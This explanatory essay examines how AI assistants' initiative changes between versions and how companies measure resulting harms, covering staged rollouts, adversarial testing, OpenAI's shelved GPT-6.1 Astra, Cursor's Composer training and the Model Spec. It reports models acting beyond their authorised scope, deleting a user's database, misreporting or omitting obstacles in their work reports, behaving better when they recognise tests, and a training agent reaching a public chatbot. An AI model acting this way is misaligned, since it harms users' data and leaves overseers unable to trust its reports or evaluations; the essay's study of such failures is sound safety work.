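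With a staged release, the company gives a new version to a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Bing (2013) described starting many features with a small experiment and then expanding them to about 10% of users. Its software automatically shut down experiments that severely hurt key metrics. If the assistant in the example has a million sessions a day, a 10% stage would take about 24 days to reach 2.35 million sessions, with an equally large group on the old version for comparison. In that time the new version would cause about 47 severe failures, instead of about 470 if everyone had it. Staging would also limit the damage on the day the accounting service changed its format. But some users would still lose their databases before the company could measure how often this happens.

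A long-term comparison group stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one, which gives slow failures time to appear. If the company kept 1% of its million daily sessions on the old version, it would need about 785,000 sessions from that group, or 11 weeks, to detect the difference in severe failures. This is fewer than 2.35 million because the other 99% of sessions give a very precise estimate of the new version's failure rate.

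In eleven weeks, though, a product that changes as often as Cursor's Composer would go through hundreds of updates, and the comparison would measure only their combined effect. Users in the comparison group would also miss improvements, including security fixes. A comparison group would be more practical for a change that lasts through many versions, such as a new default for permission prompts, but it still wouldn't measure harm to people who don't use the product.

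Adversarial testing means deliberately putting the assistant in situations where it is likely to do harm. Suppose severe failures happen only when the assistant has access to a live database and something blocks its task, which is the case in one session in 1,000. Suppose also that the old version fails in 1% of these sessions and the new one in 2%. If testers stage only such situations, they need about 2,300 sessions per version, a thousandth of what the A/B test would need, and no user loses data. They can also count damage to outsiders, since they control the whole environment.

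OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several tests of this kind, including whether the model respects warnings and the automatic reviewer's decisions. It also has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal Codex traffic. In staged tests, testers have to guess which situations are dangerous and how often they occur, and a simulation based on real traffic can help with this.

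A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. Low failure rates in staged tests are therefore weaker evidence that newer models behave well.

Tests can also do real damage if their agents have internet access, as in the Medicare incident, and someone has to review what the agents did. OpenAI has been spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, Information Age reports, and has notified over 100 organisations. Live monitoring can be much faster. In September, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes when an agent in training, which should have been offline, reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.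 The company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run.

A company can act on some failures without measuring how often they happen. NDTV (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion of Lemkin's database "should never be possible", and that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions categorically. One incident could not be statistically significant, but it showed that the agent had access it didn't need. Restricting that access protects users whatever the failure rate is. This works less well when the agent needs the dangerous access to do its job, such as when a customer asks it to clean up a live database.

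### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October, because of internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on without asking for permission, and it didn't always report its actions accurately. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but OpenAI hasn't said which ones.

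Mint reports that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra improved on its predecessor in "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Users would probably have noticed this improvement. It resembles the trade-off in the invented example, where more finished work came with more unauthorised actions. OpenAI hasn't published rates for either, so we can't calculate whether the extra finished work would have been worth the risk.

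We also don't know whether OpenAI ran an A/B test of GPT-6.1 Astra, or what one would have shown. Users might have preferred the model because it finished more, especially if its reports left out what had gone wrong. OpenAI's decision to shelve it is consistent with the company's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. But OpenAI had admitted to the Medicare breach only days earlier and was under unusual scrutiny, so the decision isn't strong evidence of what it would do otherwise.

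OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the card's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra. But users who rely on its reports are less likely to notice a failure than they would be with GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September.

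## How much of the change between versions came from user signals?

Nobody can work out how much of the change came from user signals using what the companies have published, because they changed many other things in the same releases. While they were collecting ratings and data on which edits users kept, they also trained models on tasks that software can check, competed on benchmarks, rewrote the models' instructions, sold agents to businesses and built more capable models. Any of these could have increased an assistant's initiative even if users' reactions had no effect.

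Improved capability alone could make a new version of an assistant ask fewer questions. Suppose an assistant corrects a spreadsheet formula if it is at least 75% sure what the user wants, and otherwise asks. On a typical request it is 70% sure, so it asks. With a better model, it is 80% sure about the same request and makes the correction, even though the company's reward, the users' preferences and the threshold haven't changed.

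### Training on simulated work

Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions, but also on a lot of simulated work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained an existing model, Kimi K2.5, further on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in environments that imitate Cursor sessions, rewarding correct, concise and well-engineered code. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%.

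Some of this training is directly relevant to initiative. Composer 2 can summarise its work during a long job and carry on from the summary. Cursor applies the reward for the final result to every step, including the summaries, so the model learns to write summaries that help it finish alone. Cursor also penalises the model for leaving items on its to-do lists undone.

Another penalty depends on how much effort the model spends:

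penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted total of the text the model processes, its tool calls and its turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to finish small fixes quickly, but only weakly to cut short a job that is already long. Cursor chose this shape because it believes developers notice extra effort more on easy tasks. Users' experience influenced the reward through the engineers' judgement rather than through measured reactions.

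The rewards that Cursor lists for this stage don't include users' reactions. Usage may still have had an indirect effect, because the company chose training tasks to reflect the most common uses of its product. Cursor also didn't want the model to take initiative in every situation. It built an "eager editing" evaluation from questions that the model should answer without changing the code, and another evaluation from ambiguous requests.

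Composer 2's training shows that a company can encourage longer independent work without user signals, but not how much each reward contributed. Anthropic's account of its login-screen tasks is more specific because it links one habit to the tasks that rewarded it.

### Instructions, benchmarks and business customers

A few sentences in a prompt can also change how long a model keeps working. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends telling an agent to keep going until it has solved the problem, to look things up instead of guessing and, optionally, to plan before each tool call. OpenAI found that these instructions together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by "close to 20%" and turned the model from something like a chatbot into a much more "eager" agent.

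OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the 20% gain from the three instructions is in percentage points or relative to the score without them. The model scored about 55% with the company's full setup, so without the instructions it would have scored roughly 35% if the gain is in points, or 46% if it is relative. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it reported a gain of 21.4 points over GPT-4o on the same benchmark. If the 20% means points, the three instructions made about as much difference as the new model, although the two comparisons may have used different setups. The 20% is for all three instructions together, so we can't tell how much came from asking the model to persist.

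OpenAI later stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results because, as Cursor notes, it found evidence that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Memorization matters less when comparing two prompts for the same model.

Benchmarks like this give companies a reason to want persistent models regardless of how users react. Tests decide the score, and the model has no user to question. In its sample prompt for the benchmark, OpenAI tells the model to solve the problem "autonomously before coming back to me". The example bug report that follows contains only "Typerror...". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging, then lists the project's files to look for clues. A colleague given the same report would probably have asked what it meant.

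Business customers wanted persistence too. Cursor tested GPT-5 before its release and found, according to OpenAI, that the model sometimes interrupted longer tasks to ask for clarification or next steps. Cursor told the model that it should "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan", since users could reject its edits afterwards. OpenAI says the new prompt improved performance on longer tasks but gives no figure. Cursor also had to reduce GPT-5's searching on small tasks. An instruction to gather information thoroughly had helped older models, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on those tasks.

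Cursor may have come to prefer fewer interruptions by seeing which edits its users kept or rejected. If so, user signals influenced how GPT-5 behaved in Cursor, but OpenAI would have seen only a customer's opinion. Business demand and user signals are therefore not entirely separate causes.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has changed in ways that could both raise and lower initiative. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists two defaults from the first version in 2024: "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping". In that version, OpenAI (2024) also wanted interactive assistants to be chatty and ask clarifying questions by default.

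By February 2025, the guideline in OpenAI's Model Spec was to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to thezvi's list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The assistant can thus state an assumption instead of asking a question. In the same version, OpenAI (2025) warned of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop".

In September 2025, OpenAI added the principles that agents should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) requires the assistant to seek approval before going beyond that scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, the assistant should offer to archive them instead, so the user can recover them. In the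 same version, OpenAI tells the assistant to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and warns that too many confirmations could teach users to approve everything.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* link the September principles to the launch of ChatGPT Agent and related research. More generally, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes updates to public feedback, problems found internally, policy changes, and new capabilities and products. Public feedback includes published criticism of the Model Spec as well as reactions to the models, so a change that OpenAI credits to feedback may have nothing to do with ratings.

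The Model Spec also describes intended behavior, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the opposite. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the spec, using 596 short text prompts. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of the increase came from changes to the rules after OpenAI trained the older models. The prompts don't cover agents, so the results can't show whether the models became better at staying within an agreed scope.

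Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should disclose how they make models follow model specs and how well the models do so. That would help outsiders distinguish a rule OpenAI deliberately trained into a model from a habit the model picked up elsewhere.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A randomised product test is the best evidence of how users respond to a new version, but it usually can't show why the version behaves differently. If one version finishes more work and its users return more often, the test doesn't show whether user signals, a benchmark or a new prompt made it finish more. The test can show the effect of user signals only when the versions differ in nothing but their use of those signals, as in Meta's experiment with heart reactions.

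A company has the records to explain why a version changed. OpenAI reports that in January 2026 it reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because "we observed users prefer faster responses". In March, it wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends, "directly reflects user feedback". OpenAI gave no reason for a second update that month, which cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". These notes are good evidence that users influenced particular changes, but they include no measurements, and the company decides which explanations to publish.

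If the tasks and settings stay the same, a before-and-after comparison can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not what caused the change. Aider's comparisons show how much a setting as minor as the edit format can matter.

A simulation shows only what a model can learn from a given set of reactions. Usage trends are the weakest evidence of what caused a change, because the users and the product's defaults change along with the models.

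The table puts cases of each kind in that order.

| Evidence | Case | Change in initiative | Did user signals cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised test | Heart reward at Meta | Fewer closing questions | Yes |
| Randomised test | Copilot's next edit suggestions | Mostly fewer suggestions | In part |
| Randomised test | Unrequested pictures at Meta | More | Unclear |
| Company account | Cursor's Tab | Fewer suggestions | Yes |
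| Company account | Composer's evasive questions | Fewer edits, until Cursor stepped in | Yes |
| Company account | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Not measured | In part, for flattery |
| Company account | ChatGPT's router | Less automatic reasoning | Reportedly |
| Company account | Automatic review in Claude Code | Fewer permission prompts | In part |
| Company account | Claude's search for credentials | More | No |
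| Before and after | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Mixed | Complaints set the goal |
| Before and after | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mixed | Unknown |
| Simulation | Hidden booking errors | False claims of success | Yes |
| Simulation | Questions scored by final answers | More questions | Yes, from simulated users |
| Usage trend | Requests to ChatGPT | Smaller share for finished work | Unknown |
| Usage trend | Longest turns in Claude Code | Longer | Unknown |

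In these rows, user signals seem to have reduced initiative more often than they increased it, but counting them would be misleading because reductions are easier to trace. Companies often reduce initiative in response to a specific complaint and explain what they did. Increases tend to arrive with a new model, along with better training data, new prompts and greater capability. User signals could have contributed to many of them without leaving any public evidence.

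### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure what user signals contribute, a company could train copies of the same model with and without them, keeping everything else the same. It would then give all the copies the same new tasks, with identical prompts and tools, and measure three things:

- how many clear requests the assistant completes, such as correcting a total;
- how often it takes unrequested actions, such as deleting rows that only look like duplicates;
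- how often it asks a clarifying question, both when it needs the answer and when it doesn't.

The company should report these results separately. It also needs to make sure that the copies without user signals don't get less training than the others. It could do this by training them on the same conversations with the users' reactions shuffled at random, so that the scores carry no information about what users liked.

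One copy of each kind isn't enough, because two training runs can produce different habits by chance. Suppose the rate of unrequested actions varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a gap of two points or more would appear about 35% of the time even if user signals had no effect. Testing the two models on more tasks wouldn't help, since that only measures the same two models more precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of two points, the company would need about nine runs of each kind. It could save money by starting every run from the same partly trained model and repeating only the last stage.

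Even then, there may be no single answer to how much of a change came from user signals. Suppose an old version, trained without them, takes unrequested actions in 10% of its responses, and a new version, trained with them, does so in 20%. The company fills in the missing combinations:

| Everything else in training | Without user signals | With user signals |
|---|---|---|
| As in the old version | 10% | 11% |
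| As in the new version | 17% | 20% |

User signals add one point to the old training and three points to the new. Of the ten-point rise, the other changes alone explain seven points and user signals alone explain one. The remaining two appear only when the company combines user signals with the other changes. This could happen if, for example, a more capable model finds more ways to please users by doing extra work. It is fair to attribute either 10% or 30% of the rise to user signals, depending on whether those two points are included.

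Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta used much of this design, but it tested a chatbot and didn't measure unrequested actions or clarifying questions. Cursor could run a more relevant experiment, because its evaluations for eager editing and ambiguous requests already measure much of what it would need to compare.

To detect the effect of choosing which candidate model to release, which an experiment on training would miss, the company could run the same tasks on the finalists from earlier releases and compare each winner with the candidates it beat. If the winners took more unrequested actions in release after release, selection probably favoured that habit or something that came with it. This comparison would require no new training, but the company would need to have kept the losing models.
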